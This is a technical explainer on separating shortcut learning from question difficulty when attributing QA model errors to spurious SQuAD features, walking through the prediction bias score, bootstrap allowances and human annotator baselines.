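# Attributing a model's errors to spurious dataset features while controlling for question difficulty

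## What does it mean to blame a model's errors on a dataset feature?

A question-answering model often makes more mistakes on questions that lack some superficial cue, such as a word from the question right beside the answer. The model may have learned to rely on the cue instead of the passage. But questions without the cue may also be harder for people as well as models. Researchers have to separate these two possibilities before they can blame the model's errors on a dataset feature. Several measures exist for this, including prediction bias, which *Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues, 2023) proposed for question answering. It compares a model's accuracy on two groups of questions, with human annotators' answers as a baseline for difficulty.

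In extractive question answering, a model receives a passage and a question and must return a span, or stretch of words, from the passage. Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, give the example question "When did building activity occur on St. Kazimierz Church?" The passage describes building work in palaces and churches and gives the years for three of them, including "St. Kazimierz Church (1688-1692)". The answer, 1688–1692, comes directly after the church's name. Someone could find it by looking for a date beside that name, without reading the rest of the passage.

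A contrasting example from *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) is the question "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" According to the passage, two of Tesla's uncles raised money in January of that year "to help him leave Gospić for Prague", so the answer is Prague. The nearest content word that the passage shares with the question is "Tesla's", which is separated from "Prague" by eleven words. Another place name, Gospić, is closer to "Tesla's", so the rule "answer near the question's words" gives the wrong city.

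### SQuAD and its metrics

The Tesla question comes from the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), which most research in this area relies on. To build it, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (*SQuAD*, 2016) had crowdworkers read paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles, write up to five questions on each paragraph and highlight the answers in the text. This produced 107,785 question-answer pairs. For every question in the development and test sets, which researchers hold back from training, other workers supplied at least two more answers. A question can therefore have several reference answers, which may differ.

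The standard metrics are exact match and F1. Exact match is the share of a model's answers that are identical to at least one reference answer after removing punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's words that are in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that are in the model's answer), computed against the best-matching reference. Suppose the only reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and a model returns "monsoon trough". Exact match is 0, precision is 1 and recall is 2 out of 4, so F1 is about 0.67. If another annotator had highlighted "monsoon trough", both metrics would be 1. On the SQuAD test set, people reach 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1 against each other, and most of their mismatches are disagreements like this one about where an answer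 begins and ends.

### Why a model could learn the wrong rule

Training adjusts a model until it returns the highlighted spans. On the church question, a rule about closeness and a real understanding of the passage lead to the same span, so training on that example doesn't favour understanding. The effect on the model depends on how often the two coincide. The SQuAD interface disabled copy-and-paste and reminded workers to use their own words, yet their questions still shared many words with the passages. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2018) reports that for 76.3% of SQuAD's development questions, the answer is in the sentence that shares the most words with the question. A passage has about five sentences on average, so choosing one at random would succeed around one time in five.

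Weissenborn and colleagues measured how much a model gains from this overlap by giving a plain neural network one extra piece of information, a marker on every passage word that also occurs in the question. F1 on the development set rose from 58.2% to 71.8%, which shows that the position of those words carries a lot of information about the answer. The jump does not prove that the network was using a bad rule, because any competent reader needs to know which words the question contains.

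Such rules may also be quicker to learn. In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) made two versions of each of several thousand SQuAD questions, both reworded by machine translation to share few words with the answer sentence. The challenging version kept the whole passage. The easier version dropped every sentence containing another possible answer of the same type, so that a "who" question could be answered by finding the only person mentioned. BERT, a language model from 2018, reached 90% F1 on its training questions after 250 steps with the easier versions and after about 350 with the challenging ones.

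Mikula and colleagues call a feature spurious if it fits the training data but at least one valid example of the task contradicts it. The Tesla question is a counterexample to closeness. Under this strict definition, a spurious feature can still be a sensible clue that works most of the time. A shortcut is a rule for answering that uses a spurious feature instead of the intended skill.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with pictures of stars and moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A simple network classified new images with the same layout very well. When the shapes appeared elsewhere, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned location rather than shape. The first test was in-distribution, meaning that its images came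 from the same source as the training images and had the same regularities. Such a test cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule if both work on that source.

The usual response is to test on out-of-distribution (OOD) data. In question answering, this mostly means using another dataset for the same task with a different origin, as Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) describe in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* The score on the new dataset is hard to interpret. If the new dataset contains the same shortcut, as it may, the score won't show that the model relies on it. The new questions may also be harder. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) reports that human F1 differs by 10 points between SQuAD and NewsQA, a dataset of questions on news stories. It also notes that such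 datasets differ in their source texts, crowdworkers and way of collecting questions at the same time.

### Difficulty as a confounder

A more direct test uses a single dataset. Researchers split its questions into two segments by whether the suspected feature is present, then compare the model's accuracy on each. The difference, in percentage points, is the raw gap. Sugawara and colleagues did this with BiDAF, a neural reading-comprehension model that was among the best on SQuAD in 2017 and is now long out of date. BiDAF scored 71.4% exact match when the answer was in the sentence most similar to the question and 56.6% when it was not, a raw gap of 14.8 points.

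The 14.8 points may not be due only to a shortcut, because questions whose answers lie far from the question's own words are often harder for other reasons. Their wording often differs from the passage, or they need some outside knowledge. In the Tesla question, for example, the passage never uses the word "move", so the reader has to work out that leaving one town for another is a move. The feature therefore varies together with the question's intrinsic difficulty (how hard it is for competent answerers in general), which statisticians call confounding, and the difference between the two segments can reflect both.

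Sugawara and colleagues found some evidence that this happens in SQuAD. They classed a question as hard if the answer was outside the passage sentence most similar to the question and BiDAF scored zero when it saw only the question's first two words. They classed the rest as easy, then read 30 questions of each kind without knowing which were which. Among the questions suitable for testing reading, 47.8% of the hard ones required knowledge from outside the passage, compared with 22.7% of the easy ones. Matching words was enough to answer 21.7% of the hard ones and 59.1% of the easy ones. In the full samples, 13.3% of the hard questions and 3.3% of the easy ones were ambiguous, meaning they had more than one defensible answer. The samples are small (13.3% is four questions), and BiDAF's own failures helped define the hard subset, so the contrast is not due to the answer's position alone. Still,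 ambiguity and the need for outside knowledge make a question harder for people too.

Other features may have little to do with difficulty. Rajpurkar and colleagues measured how far the grammar of a question differs from that of the sentence containing its answer. As the difference grew, the F1 of their own statistical model fell steadily, while human F1 stayed level. Researchers therefore have to check each feature separately for confounding with difficulty.

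### Three claims that a gap can suggest

The weakest claim is that errors are more common where the feature is absent. A raw gap in error rates supports this directly if the segments are large enough, but the claim may be true even if the model doesn't use the feature.

If the feature's absence causes the errors, then moving "Prague" next to "Tesla" and changing nothing else would make a model that had got the question wrong get it right. This could be true even if the model doesn't use a shortcut. When the two words are far apart, other possible answers, such as Gospić, can appear between them, and a model that does interpret the whole sentence might pick one of those by mistake, much as a hurried person would.

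The claim that a model relies on a shortcut is about the rule behind its answers, including the correct ones. A model relies on a spurious feature to the extent that its answers would change if the feature changed and everything else stayed the same. The feature is a shortcut if the model uses it in place of the intended skill. A model can rely heavily on closeness and still make few errors if closeness gives the right answer to most of the test questions, as it does for the one about the church.

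A model's answers can fit a rule that the model doesn't use, and the difference is easy to miss. Weissenborn and colleagues examined the answers of FastQA, a model they had designed around the rule that an answer should be of the right type (a date for "when") and lie close to important words of the question. They judged that about 44 of 50 correct answers fitted this rule and that about 35 of 55 errors came from applying it. They concluded that their model, and probably others, mostly learn the rule. The correct answers are weak evidence for that, because a careful reader would give many of the same ones. The errors are better evidence, but individual cases can be unclear. When asked which religion the Yuan discouraged in order to support Buddhism, FastQA picked "Tibetan", which is right next to "Buddhism" in the passage. But the correct answer, Taoism, is only two words further on, and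 FastQA could equally have made the mistake because it is bad at recognizing what counts as a religion.

### Splitting a gap by difficulty

An invented example shows how difficulty alone can produce a gap. Suppose every question is easy or hard, and a model correctly answers 95% of easy questions and 65% of hard ones, whether or not the feature is present. The feature is present in segment A, where 80% of the questions are easy, and absent in segment B, where 50% of the questions are easy.

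| | Share of easy questions | Accuracy on easy | Accuracy on hard | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment A | 80% | 95% | 65% | 89% |
| Segment B, same rates as A | 50% | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| Segment B, lower rates | 50% | 90% | 55% | 72.5% |

Overall accuracy is 0.80 × 95 + 0.20 × 65 = 89% in A and 0.50 × 95 + 0.50 × 65 = 80% in B. The raw gap is 9 points even though the model does not use the feature. The gap comes entirely from the mix of questions. The share of easy questions is 30 percentage points lower in B, and accuracy is 30 points higher on easy questions than on hard ones, so the difference in mix lowers B's accuracy by 0.30 × 30 = 9 points.

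Now let the model do worse in B at both levels, with 90% on easy questions and 55% on hard ones. Accuracy in B drops to 72.5% and the raw gap grows to 16.5 points. The mix of questions has not changed and still accounts for 9 points. The other 7.5 arise within the difficulty levels: half of B's questions are easy and lose 5 points, half are hard and lose 10, and 0.50 × 5 + 0.50 × 10 = 7.5. In general, if p is the share of easy questions in a segment, e the accuracy on easy questions and h the accuracy on hard ones, then

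gap = (p_A − p_B)(e_A − h_A) + p_B(e_A − e_B) + (1 − p_B)(h_A − h_B)

The first term is the part due to difficulty, and the other two add up to the part within difficulty levels. Demographers have split differences between groups in this way since the 1950s, and economists later applied the same arithmetic to wages.

The split depends somewhat on whether the difference in difficulty mix is weighted by A's accuracy rates, as above, or by B's. B's accuracy is 35 points higher on easy questions than on hard ones, so using B's rates, difficulty accounts for 10.5 of the same 16.5-point total, and the other 6 points remain within difficulty levels.

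The part within levels is also not the same as reliance, because two levels are coarse and the hard questions in B might be harder than the hard questions in A. The difficulty labels also have to come from somewhere other than the model under test. If a researcher labeled a question hard because this model got it wrong, errors caused by a shortcut would be counted as effects of difficulty. This is one reason to use human annotators.

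### Why the split matters

When a model's errors come from a shortcut, the remedy is to change its training data. Lai and colleagues trained BiDAF on different mixtures of their paired questions and tested it on challenging ones. It scored 69% F1 when all the training questions were challenging and 55% when 90% of them had a shortcut, while its score on shortcut questions barely changed. Part of that drop may have come from training on fewer challenging questions, but the remedy would still be to change the mix of training data.

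That remedy would do little for the ambiguous questions that Sugawara and colleagues found, which need better wording or more reference answers. Questions that depend on outside knowledge need a model that has that knowledge. A team that attributed all 16.5 points in the example to a shortcut would try to train away 9 points that have another source.

The same issue comes up in neighbouring fields. To guide improvements to a model, *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) splits its change in performance on new data into three parts: more of the harder examples that were already common in training, a changed relation between features and outcomes, and examples that were rare or absent in training. In fairness research, *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) divides the difference in error between two groups of people into bias, variance and noise, where noise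 is the error that remains for even the best possible model with the information available. If noise differs between the groups, no model can close the gap without more information or extra error. Suppose the hard questions in the invented example were hard only because they were ambiguous, and no model could score above 65% on them. A model that scored as high as possible on both segments would still have the 9-point gap, and training could remove it only by making the model worse on segment A.

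## How is the gap between two segments turned into a bias score?

A raw gap depends partly on which questions happen to be in the dataset. With a few hundred questions in a segment, a fresh set from the same source could move the gap by several points. Mikula and colleagues deal with this by taking an allowance for sampling error off the gap, and the remainder is their prediction bias score. The calculation has five steps:

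1. Write a heuristic, a small program that gives every question a number for one suspected spurious feature, such as the number of words between the answer and the nearest question word.
2. Choose a threshold. Questions with values up to the threshold form one segment and the rest form the other.
3. Draw 800 questions at random from one segment, compute the model's exact match on them, and repeat until there are 100 results. Do the same for the other segment.
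4. For each segment, find the 2.5% quantile and the 97.5% quantile, which cut off the lowest and the highest 2.5% of its 100 results.
5. Subtract the upper quantile of the worse segment from the lower quantile of the better one. If the result is negative, the score is zero.

Steps 3 and 4 are a form of bootstrapping, a standard way to estimate how much a result depends on the particular sample. Instead of collecting new questions, the researcher draws repeatedly from the questions at hand and sees how much the result varies. If L is a segment's lower quantile and U its upper quantile, then

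prediction bias = max(0, L_better − U_worse)

The score is the distance between the two intervals, or zero if they overlap. The published formula subtracts in both directions and keeps whichever result is positive. A researcher therefore doesn't have to predict which segment will be harder, but a gap in the unexpected direction counts as much as one in the expected direction.

In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) had already split test sets by spurious features. They searched the training data of two tasks for features that appeared with particular answers more often than chance would predict. In one task, multiple-choice common-sense questions, the word "fountain" appeared unusually often in correct options. A test question was therefore easy if "fountain" was in the correct option and hard if it was in a wrong one,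 because the cue then pointed to the wrong answer. They left out questions with cues pointing both ways and reported the plain difference in accuracy between the two subsets.

Only 82 of the multiple-choice questions were easy, while 372 were hard. If a model answers 85% of 82 questions correctly, the usual 95% margin of error is nearly 8 points in either direction, so a moderate gap could be due to chance.

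### The seven heuristics

Mikula and colleagues wrote heuristics for seven features of SQuAD. They took five of the features from earlier reports of model errors and added two, entity matches and subject position, from their own observations. The percentages below are shares of the 10,570 questions in SQuAD's development set.

| Feature | What the heuristic computes | Threshold | Questions in the worse segment |
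|---|---|---|---|
| Word distance | Words between the answer and the nearest question word in the passage | 7 | 1,651 (16%) |
| Shared words | Number of different words that occur in both the question and the passage | 3 | 3,281 (31%) |
| Answer position | Which sentence of the passage contains the answer | none given | none given |
| Keyword similarity | Similarity between the words of the question and of the answer | 0.1 | 954 (9%) |
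| Answer length | Number of words in the answer | 4 | 3,124 (30%) |
| Entity matches | Number of names in the passage of the type that the question asks for | 0 | 5,006 (47%) |
| Subject position | Whether the answer comes before the question's subject, after it, or after several mentions of it | 1 | 1,672 (16%) |

Word distance tests the closeness rule. In the question about St. Kazimierz Church, the dates come directly after the church's name, so the distance is 0 and the question is in the near segment. The Tesla question is less clear. "Prague" is eleven words from "Tesla's", which would put the question in the far segment. But the question also contains "to", which occurs in the passage five words before "Prague". If the heuristic counts common words like this, the question is in the near segment even though the closeness rule gives the wrong city. The authors don't mention excluding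 common words.

The shared-words heuristic counts the question's words that appear anywhere in the passage, regardless of where the answer is. Models may look for these words, which is harder when the passage contains few of them. The answer-position heuristic tests whether models rely on the answer being in the first two sentences. The authors chose thresholds using BERT-Base, which scored zero on this feature. This is probably why they list no best threshold for it.

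The suspected shortcut is to choose an answer whose keywords match the question. The study measured keyword similarity with TF-IDF, which gives a word more weight if it is frequent in a text and rare in the collection as a whole. Each text becomes a list of word weights, and the similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their lists. The cosine is 0 if the texts share no words and 1 if their weights are in the same proportions.

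The paper gives the size of each worse segment but not which side of the threshold it is on. For word distance, the worse segment is presumably the questions above 7. For keyword similarity, it is probably also the questions above the threshold, because answers in SQuAD rarely repeat words from the question, so most similarities should be close to 0. If so, BERT-Base did worse when the keywords matched, the opposite of what the suspected shortcut would produce. The formula gives a positive score whichever segment is worse.

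Answer length is simpler. Most SQuAD answers are short, and a model may have learned to return only a few words.

The entity heuristic uses spaCy, a language-processing library, to label the names in a passage. For a "who" question, it counts the people. The suspicion behind it was that models just look for a name of the right type and may choose the wrong one when there are several. But a threshold of 0 only separates passages with no matching name from those with at least one. It puts a "who" question about a passage with one person in the same segment as a question about a passage with ten, even though the first is easy for a model that only looks for a name.

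SpaCy also finds the question's subject for the subject-position heuristic. The paper doesn't give the numbers for the three possible positions. If they are 0, 1 and 2 in the order listed, the threshold of 1 separates answers that come after several mentions of the subject from all the others.

A heuristic can differ from the feature it is meant to capture. Štefánik and colleagues, who used the same software in 2025, describe the shared-words shortcut as the assumption that the answer contains words from the question, but the original heuristic compares the question with the passage. They describe the entity shortcut as choosing the first name of the right type, but the original heuristic counts names and ignores their order. A score is therefore evidence about the number the heuristic computes, and a researcher needs a separate argument to connect the score to a particular shortcut.

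### Choosing the threshold

Mikula and colleagues chose each threshold by computing BERT-Base's prediction bias at every candidate value and keeping the value that gave the highest score. The candidates went up in steps of 0.1 between 0 and 1 and in steps of 1 above that. Each segment had to contain at least 1,600 questions, twice the size of a resample. They allowed a smaller segment if only one threshold gave a significant gap and the segment had more than 800 questions. Keyword similarity, with 954 questions in its worse segment, must be such an exception.

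The minimum segment size may have cut the search short for word distance. The worse segment has 1,651 questions, only 51 more than the minimum. Raising the threshold from 7 to 8 would remove every question with a distance of exactly 8, and if there are more than 51 of these, the segment would be too small. The gap may be larger for answers much further from the question's words, but the search could not test thresholds that high.

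All the other models are then scored using BERT-Base's thresholds. Every model is therefore tested on the same two sets of questions, which makes their scores easier to compare. This also puts BERT-Base at a disadvantage, because the thresholds are where its own gaps are largest, and another model might have its largest gap at a different distance. When BERT-Base has a higher bias score than another model, some of the difference may come from this choice of thresholds.

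### How large is the sampling allowance?

Suppose a model answers 92% of questions correctly in one segment and 80% in the other, a raw gap of 12 points. A normal approximation gives roughly the same score as the bootstrap. For an accuracy p measured on n questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the two quantiles lie about 1.96 standard errors below and above p.

With 800 questions per resample, the standard error is 0.96 points in the better segment and 1.41 in the worse one. The lower quantile of the better segment is 92 − 1.9 = 90.1%, and the upper quantile of the worse segment is 80 + 2.8 = 82.8%. The score is 90.1 − 82.8 = 7.3 points, which is 4.7 points less than the raw gap of 12.

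The following table applies the same approximation to other cases.

| Accuracy in the two segments | Questions per resample | Raw gap | Allowance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% and 80% | 800 | 12 | 4.7 | 7.3 |
| 92% and 80% | 3,200 | 12 | 2.3 | 9.7 |
| 87% and 83% | 800 | 4 | 4.9 | 0 |
| 98% and 92% | 800 | 6 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| 53% and 47% | 800 | 6 | 6.9 | 0 |

With 3,200 questions per resample instead of 800, the same accuracies would give a score of 9.7 rather than 7.3. The usual bootstrap draws as many questions as the segment contains, so its intervals get narrower as the dataset grows. Here the number is always 800, so the allowance would stay about the same even if SQuAD had ten times as many questions. The advantage of a fixed number is that features with small segments get roughly the same allowance as features with large ones, but the absolute size of a score then depends partly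 on which number is chosen.

Near 85% accuracy, the allowance is about 5 points, and any smaller raw gap scores zero. A model can therefore score zero even when one segment is harder for it than the other. The allowance also depends on accuracy, as the last two rows of the table show. A 6-point gap scores 3.1 for a model that is right about 95% of the time and zero for one that is right half the time, which makes it harder to compare strong models with weak ones.

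Part of the allowance comes from subtracting one quantile from the other, which assumes that sampling error is unfavorable in both segments at once. The standard error of the difference between two independent accuracies is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. In the example, that is √(0.96² + 1.41²) = 1.71 points, which would make the allowance 3.3 points instead of 4.7. If the calculation also used the real segment sizes for word distance, 1,651 and 8,919 questions, the allowance would be 2.0 points and the score 10.0.

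The score also varies somewhat from run to run, because the 2.5% quantile of 100 results depends on the few lowest ones, which differ each time. In the example, scores from repeated runs on the same answers would have a standard deviation of about half a point. The developers of EquiBoots, a toolkit for comparing a model's results between groups of people, recommend more than 5,000 resamples, which would reduce the standard deviation to less than a tenth of a point. Mikula and colleagues advise against ranking two features by how strongly they bias a model when the scores are very close.

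Bootstrapping normally means drawing with replacement, so the same question can appear several times in one resample. The paper doesn't specify whether its resamples were drawn this way, and the choice matters for small segments. If 800 of the 954 questions in the keyword-similarity segment were drawn without replacement, each resample would contain most of the segment and the results would vary much less. With accuracies of 92% and 80%, the allowance for this feature would then be 2.9 points and the score 9.1. For word distance, whose worse segment is larger, the same accuracies would give an allowance of 3.8 points and a score of 8.2.

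### Why the worse segment's accuracy matters

A score can fall because the model got worse. Suppose the model in the example drops from 92% to 85% on the better segment and stays at 80% on the other. The raw gap is now 5 points, which is less than the allowance of 5.2, so the score falls from 7.3 to zero. Mikula and colleagues therefore report accuracy on the worse segment next to each score.

Their own experiments include such a case. They trained BERT-Base with LearnedMixin, a debiasing method, to reduce its reliance on keyword similarity. The score fell from 2.6 to zero, which alone would suggest complete success, but accuracy on the worse segment also fell, from 75.4% to 72.3%. For the score to reach zero, accuracy on the better segment must have fallen by more than 5 points.

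If the worse segment's accuracy rises by about as much as the score falls, the model has improved where it was weak and the better segment's accuracy has stayed about the same. If the worse segment's accuracy doesn't change, the score fell because the model became less accurate on the better segment.

In 2025, Štefánik and colleagues kept the split into segments but reported the relative drop in accuracy instead of the difference in percentage points. A fall from 92% to 80% is a relative drop of 13%, and so is a fall from 46% to 40%, although the first gap is 12 points and the second is only 6. The same gap in points therefore counts for more when a model is less accurate. Štefánik and colleagues still accounted for sampling error, and they describe their figures as minimal drops.

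The two papers' scores are in different units. For word distance, BERT-Base scores 8.6 points in the 2024 results and 11.6% in the 2025 results. Most of the difference may come from the unit, since 8.6 points is about 11% of an accuracy near 80%. Štefánik and colleagues also trained their own copy of the model, which could explain some of the difference.

### How certain is a positive score?

Mikula and colleagues state that the true difference between the segments is 95.06% likely to be at least as large as the score. Their calculation combines a 97.5% chance that the better segment's true accuracy is above its lower quantile with a 97.5% chance that the worse segment's is below its upper quantile. If both are true, the true difference is at least as large as the score. For independent segments, the chance of both is 0.975 × 0.975 = 95.06%.

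But the true gap can be larger than the score even if one of these conditions fails. For example, if the better segment's true accuracy is half a point below its lower quantile and the worse segment's is 2 points below its upper quantile, the true gap is 1.5 points larger than the score. Under the normal approximation, the chance that the true gap is at least as large as the score is about 99.7% for accuracies of 92% and 80%, even if each segment has only 800 questions. With the real segment sizes for word distance, the chance is above 99.99%. So 95.06% is better read as a minimum, at least for a threshold chosen in advance.

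This confidence accounts only for the sampling of questions. Each model was trained once, so the figure doesn't include how much the score would change if the same model were retrained from a different random start.

They also chose the thresholds by searching for the highest score on the same questions they later used to report the results. A threshold can score highest partly by luck, so its gap would tend to be smaller on new questions. The search may have missed a threshold with a larger gap, which is why they call their scores lower bounds. But they don't account for the chance that the search overestimated the gap at the threshold it found.

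The allowance is wide enough to cover most of this overestimate. If ten thresholds had the same true gap and independent sampling errors, the largest measured gap would be too high by about 1.5 standard errors on average, which is 1.6 points for the word-distance segments. The allowance in the example is 4.7 points. The actual overestimate is probably smaller than 1.6 points, because neighbouring thresholds put most questions in the same segments.

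Chance is also unlikely to produce a positive score. If a model's true accuracy were 85% in both word-distance segments, its measured gap would have to reach about 5 points, more than five standard errors, to give a positive score. Keyword similarity is the least secure case. If its resamples were drawn without replacement, a gap of 2.8 standard errors would be enough for a positive score, and picking the best of several thresholds makes such a gap more likely.

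A positive score is therefore good evidence of a real gap, and it probably understates the gap's size. But a model can have a positive score without relying on the feature, so the score is not a lower bound on reliance. In the invented example, the model ignored the feature but had 89% accuracy in one segment and 80% in the other, only because the first had more easy questions. Its prediction bias would be about 4.1 points. The threshold search can make this problem worse because it maximizes the gap whatever the cause, so it may select a threshold that happens to separate easy questions from hard ones. Mikula and colleagues therefore compare each model's score with a human level, found by scoring annotators' answers on the same segments.

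## How do several human annotators give a baseline for difficulty?

Human performance on SQuAD can be measured because its development questions have answers from several people. The worker who wrote each question gave the first answer. Rajpurkar and colleagues collected the additional answers from workers who saw the questions and passages but not the writers' answers. These workers had to select the shortest span that answered each question, or submit the question without marking anything if they found no such span. At least one worker left the answer blank for 2.6% of the questions. The recommended speed was five questions in two minutes, and the pay was $9 an hour.

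Rajpurkar and colleagues measured human performance by scoring the second answer to each question against the others, as if a model had given it. On the development set, exact match was 80.3% and F1 was 90.5%. Mikula and colleagues use the same answers to check whether people also do worse in one segment than in the other.

### From several answers to one number

Suppose two annotators highlight "monsoon trough" as the answer to a question and a third highlights "movement of the monsoon trough". The first two get an exact match score of 1 because their answers match each other, and the third gets 0 because its answer matches neither. Scoring every question this way gives each annotator a list of right and wrong answers, like a model's.

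The heuristic and the threshold don't depend on who is answering, so the two segments are the same for humans as for a model, and so is the rest of the calculation. It gives a prediction bias for each of the three annotators, and Mikula and colleagues report the lowest as the human level.

The "second annotator" in this calculation is most likely whoever gave the second answer to each question, because the development set covers 48 articles and workers answered questions one article at a time. The human level therefore probably describes a pool of crowdworkers rather than one person.

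If people also make more mistakes in one segment than in another, a model could have a gap of the same size without using a shortcut. Mikula and colleagues call this part of the gap natural, and they consider reducing prediction bias meaningful only down to the human level. This assumes that annotators' mistakes reflect how hard the questions are.

For answer length, BERT-Base scores 12.5, already below the human score of 13.6. Training it with LearnedMixin lowered the score to 0.9, but accuracy on long answers rose only from 69.0% to 70.4%. Accuracy on short answers must have fallen by about 10 points, from roughly 87% to 77%, so the gap narrowed mainly because the model got worse at the easier questions.

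### The human scores

| Feature | Human level | Annotators' accuracy on the worse segment |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 13.6 | 69.8% |
| Entity matches | 0.7 | 82.5% |
| Keyword similarity | 0.6 | 79.9% |
| Shared words | 0.4 | 81.5% |
| Word distance | 0.3 | 81.1% |
| Answer position | 0 | 84.0% |
| Subject position | 0 | 83.9% |
| Average | 2.2 | 80.4% |

Answer length accounts for nearly all of the average. Without it, the other six features average 0.3.

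Word distance is the clearest contrast between people and a model. BERT-Base scores 8.6 and the annotators 0.3, so difficulty seems to explain almost none of the model's gap. But the allowance for sampling error hides most of the human gap. The normal approximation, with 800 questions per resample, gives an estimate of the raw gap behind each score:

| | Accuracy on the worse segment | Score | Estimated raw gap |
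|---|---|---|---|
| Word distance, annotators | 81.1% | 0.3 | 5.4 |
| Word distance, BERT-Base | 70.7% | 8.6 | 14.2 |
| Answer length, annotators | 69.8% | 13.6 | 19.0 |
| Answer length, BERT-Base | 69.0% | 12.5 | 18.0 |

The annotators' accuracy is about 5 points lower when the answer is far from the question's words. This raw gap is 38% of BERT-Base's (5.4 out of 14.2), while the human level on the prediction bias score is 3% of BERT-Base's (0.3 out of 8.6). The estimates would be up to a point lower if the resamples contained no repeated questions, but the human gap would still be about a third of BERT-Base's. Distance affects people much less than it affects BERT-Base, but it does affect them, even though a human level of 0.3 might suggest otherwise.

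Likewise, the zeros in the human row mean that at least one annotator's gap was smaller than the allowance, which is about 5 points at these accuracies.

### Why long answers are hard for people too

The five models that Mikula and colleagues trained on SQuAD score between 10.3 and 12.5 on answer length, all below the human level. They conclude that most models depend on this feature about as much as people do. They explain that it is probably harder to decide where a long answer should begin and end.

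This is plausible because there is little choice about which words to highlight when the answer is a year. A longer phrase often has optional words at either end, and including one of them can be enough to miss an exact match. For a SQuAD question about why Warsaw's flora is so rich in species, the reference answer is the single word "location", but a model returned a 13-word span that also describes where Warsaw lies. Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, use this example to show that a longer answer can improve on the reference. Their raters compared SQuAD references with model answers that did not match them exactly, and judged 55% of the pairs equivalent.

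The difference remains under F1, a more lenient measure, so strict scoring is not the only reason for it. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that human F1 was 93.9% for dates and 95.4% for people's names, but 84.5% for clauses and 82.4% for verb phrases, which tend to be longer. Their statistical model fell much further, from 72.1% on dates to 31.2% on verb phrases.

Answer length doesn't always affect people and models in the same way. In *QuAC* (2018), a dataset of conversations in which one person questions another about a Wikipedia article, human agreement was higher for short answers, but the best model did worse on short answers than on long ones. The similar gaps on SQuAD are therefore informative, because the model's gap could have differed from the human one, but they could still have different causes. A model might cut long answers short because most of its training answers were short,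 while people might disagree about which words to include.

Some of the gap may also come from how the heuristic forms the segments. In the monsoon example, the annotators gave answers of two and five words. The threshold is 4, so the question is in the short segment if the heuristic measures the first answer and in the long segment if it measures the second. Mikula and colleagues don't specify which answer they measured.

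Disagreements like this one can make up a larger share of the smaller segment. Suppose that out of 100 questions, 70 have only short answers, 20 have only long answers and 10 have some of each. If half of those 10 go to each segment, they make up 5 of the 75 questions in the short segment (7%) and 5 of the 25 in the long segment (20%). Annotators would then agree less often in the long segment even if long answers were otherwise no harder to delimit. This imbalance would affect a model's score as well as the human level.

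### Taking the lowest of the annotators' scores

Mikula and colleagues don't explain why they report the minimum. They may have chosen it because the annotator with the smallest gap shows how evenly a competent reader can perform. But the minimum also favours annotators whose gap is small by chance. If three annotators had gaps of 2, 4 and 6, the human level would be 2, although the average is 4.

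The choice matters most when the scores are close to zero. If the two intervals overlap for just one annotator, the human level is zero, whatever the other two score. A lower baseline makes difficulty appear to explain less of a model's bias. Reporting all three scores would show how much the baseline depends on the choice of annotator.

The annotators' training also affects the baseline. Miller and colleagues doubted that crowdworkers' answers were a strong baseline, since the workers got no feedback and didn't know how much detail SQuAD answers usually include. The researchers themselves practised on 500 training questions, checking their answers against the references. They then answered about 1,000 questions from the development set and scored significantly higher than the original crowdworkers. This practice teaches people where to end an answer, so it might reduce the human gap for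 long answers in particular.

A majority vote is another option. The creators of SQuAD's second version collected an average of 4.8 answers per question and used the most common one as the human answer (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023, *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*). A vote removes many individual mistakes, so it would probably give a smaller gap than a typical single annotator would.

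### Thresholds chosen for a model

The human level uses the thresholds chosen for BERT-Base. This is reasonable for comparing people and a model on the same questions, but it doesn't show the largest gap a feature could produce for people. Readers might do well when the answer is 8 words from the nearest question word and lose track when it is 25 words away, but a threshold of 7 puts both kinds of question in the same segment.

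Searching for the threshold may also inflate BERT-Base's gap by chance, and it won't always inflate the annotators' gap by as much, so the difference between the two is probably somewhat too large. Choosing the threshold on half of the questions and measuring both gaps on the other half would avoid this.

### More references for models than for people

SQuAD's standard scoring compares a model's answer with every reference and keeps the best match. An annotator's answer can't be scored against itself, so annotators have one fewer reference than models do. *MeeQA* (2023), which introduces a dataset of questions asked during meetings, concludes that human and model results under this scheme are not comparable. Declerck and colleagues also think that comparing one annotator with two others probably underestimates human performance on SQuAD.

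A model's score can depend heavily on the number of references. Bulian and colleagues scored three models on the development set, once with a single reference per question and once with all the references, which averaged about three per question. Using all of them raised each model's F1 by about 7.5 points.

They can also change the gap between segments, because they help most where people disagree. Suppose some questions have two acceptable spans, and each person or model chooses between them at random. The rest have only one acceptable span, which everyone finds. If 10% of short-answer questions and 40% of long-answer questions have two acceptable spans, the results are:

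| References | Accuracy on short answers | Accuracy on long answers | Raw gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 80% | 15 |
| 2 | 97.5% | 90% | 7.5 |
| 3 | 98.75% | 95% | 3.75 |

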